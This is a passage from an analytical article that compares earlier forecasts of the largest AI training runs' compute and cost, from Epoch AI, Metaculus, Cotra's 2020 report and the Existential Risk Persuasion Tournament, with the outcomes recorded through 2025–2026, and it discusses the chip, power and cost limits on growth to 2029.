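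Chip supply limits growth more gradually. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, so training runs that grow 4.2-fold a year take up a larger share of the world's chips each year. By the end of 2029, that share would be about ten times what it was for Grok 4. Some of this increase is possible because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. But Epoch AI expects the leading companies to capture much more of the total within a few years, and after that their compute can't grow much faster than chip production.

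Power could be the hardest limit to get around. Epoch AI's overview lists Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, at about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts. At the same efficiency, 90 million H100-equivalents would need about 140 gigawatts, more than a quarter of average US electricity use. Newer chips will reduce this considerably, but even a fivefold improvement in efficiency would leave demand at nearly 30 gigawatts, and companies take about two years to build a one-gigawatt data centre.

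Cost looks less likely to rule out a training run of 3 × 10^29 FLOP than it would have in 2020. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train and that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows by 49% a year, which implies that such a run would cost roughly $50 billion at the end of 2029. Anthropic alone was spending on compute at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023, though this includes experiments and serving customers as well as training. The industry's capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year.

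Together, the limits on site capacity and training time make a figure near 10^29 FLOP more likely than 3 × 10^29. This estimate could plausibly be several times too high or too low.

### The contest's forecast against the record

Since Shlegeris's own forecasts aren't public, the only number to compare with the record is the crowd's median of 12.3, whose unit is uncertain.

If 12.3 is a power of ten in petaFLOP/s-days, the crowd expected Shlegeris to say about 1.7 × 10^32 FLOP. The largest training run would have to grow 17-fold every year from Grok 4 to reach that by the end of 2029, which looks far too high. A run of 10^29 FLOP would be 9.06 on the same scale, almost exactly the crowd's lower quartile.

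If 12.3 is a natural logarithm, the forecast is about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. That would be far too low, because GPT-4 had probably reached that amount by March 2023, almost seven years before the forecast period ends.

A trend that was well known in 2020 suggests, but doesn't establish, that the median forecast of 12.3 is an exponent of ten in petaFLOP/s-days. AI Impacts, a research group, recorded OpenAI's 2018 finding that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012. Continuing that trend from GPT-3 to the end of 2029 gives an exponent of about 13.5. An exponent of 12.3 corresponds to doubling every four months, which a forecaster might enter if they expected Shlegeris to follow OpenAI's trend but allow for a slight slowdown.

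Extrapolating OpenAI's trend would have given a forecast that was far too high. By July 2025, the trend implied a training run of 6 × 10^28 FLOP, about 120 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

### Forecasts that came later

Epoch AI's 2022 projection assumed much slower growth. Epoch found that compute had been doubling about every six months, and expected growth to return gradually to the older trend of doubling about every 20 months. It gave 75% of the weight to a scenario in which the fast trend could last only about eight more years.

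The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, asked instead about the cost of the largest training run. Its participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on earlier questions. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compared the superforecasters' estimates with those in Cotra's 2020 report.

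| Forecast | Median, with range where given | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, first question to resolve | 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP (6.7 × 10^23 to 3.2 × 10^24) | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI in 2022, for 2025 | 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP (2.1 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26) | About 5 × 10^26 |
| Epoch AI in 2022, for 2030 | 4.7 × 10^28 FLOP (5.1 × 10^26 to 3.0 × 10^29) | Open |
| Metaculus, question still open | 6.2 × 10^27 FLOP (6.1 × 10^26 to 9.5 × 10^28) | Open |
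| Cotra in 2020, cost by 2025 | $1 billion | $490 million for Grok 4 |
| Superforecasters in 2022, cost by end of 2024 | $35 million | Already about $60 million in 2023 |

Epoch AI described its numbers as projections and warned that they weren't its best guess. The median for 2025 was about six times too low, and the true figure was above the range. Even if the estimate of Grok 3's training compute is three times too high, that run was still just above the top of the range. By July 2025, the record for training compute had almost reached the bottom of the range for 2030. The median for 2030 could still be about right, because reaching it would now require compute to grow less than threefold a year.

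The median forecast on the open Metaculus question looks much too low, since the largest data centre now running could complete a training run of that size in about four months. Metaculus closed the question's series to new forecasts in March 2025, and the last question in the series, presumably this one, is due to resolve on 31 December 2030. Some of the forecasts may have been made years before the series closed, because it opened in January 2021 and people don't always update their entries.

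Metaculus users did better over short periods. Their forecast was about 25% too high on the first question in the series. On a question about cost, *What will the most expensive AI training run be in the following years*, their median forecast for one year was $128 million, and that year resolved at $178 million.

Cotra's cost forecast was about twice the actual figure if Grok 4 was the most expensive training run of 2025. She expected the most expensive run to be for an unreleased model, so her error may be smaller. She assumed companies would pay for very large runs because a transformative system would be so valuable.

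The superforecasters mostly started from the cost of recent training runs and added a modest increase. They expected spending to double only every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050, whereas Epoch AI finds that the cost of leading runs has been growing 3.5-fold a year. The experts' median forecast for 2024, $60 million, was higher than the superforecasters', but Hadshar reports that the experts also expected spending to grow by less than 20% a year.

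Their reasons were sensible at the time. Training costs seemed to have stayed near $10 million for several years, technology companies were cutting budgets, and DeepMind's Chinchilla results suggested that developers needed more data rather than larger models. One team thought GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. Another pointed out that OpenAI's old trend implied a run costing at least $200 million in 2021, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. The teams were right that this trend had broken, but they predicted near-stagnation when growth had only slowed to four- or fivefold a year.

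The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviewed the tournament's first 38 resolved questions and found that individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that continued the current trend. For training compute, that algorithm would have done well in 2022 but very badly in 2020, when the best-known trend was OpenAI's. A forecaster in 2020 had to judge whether GPT-3 was on that trend or already well below it.
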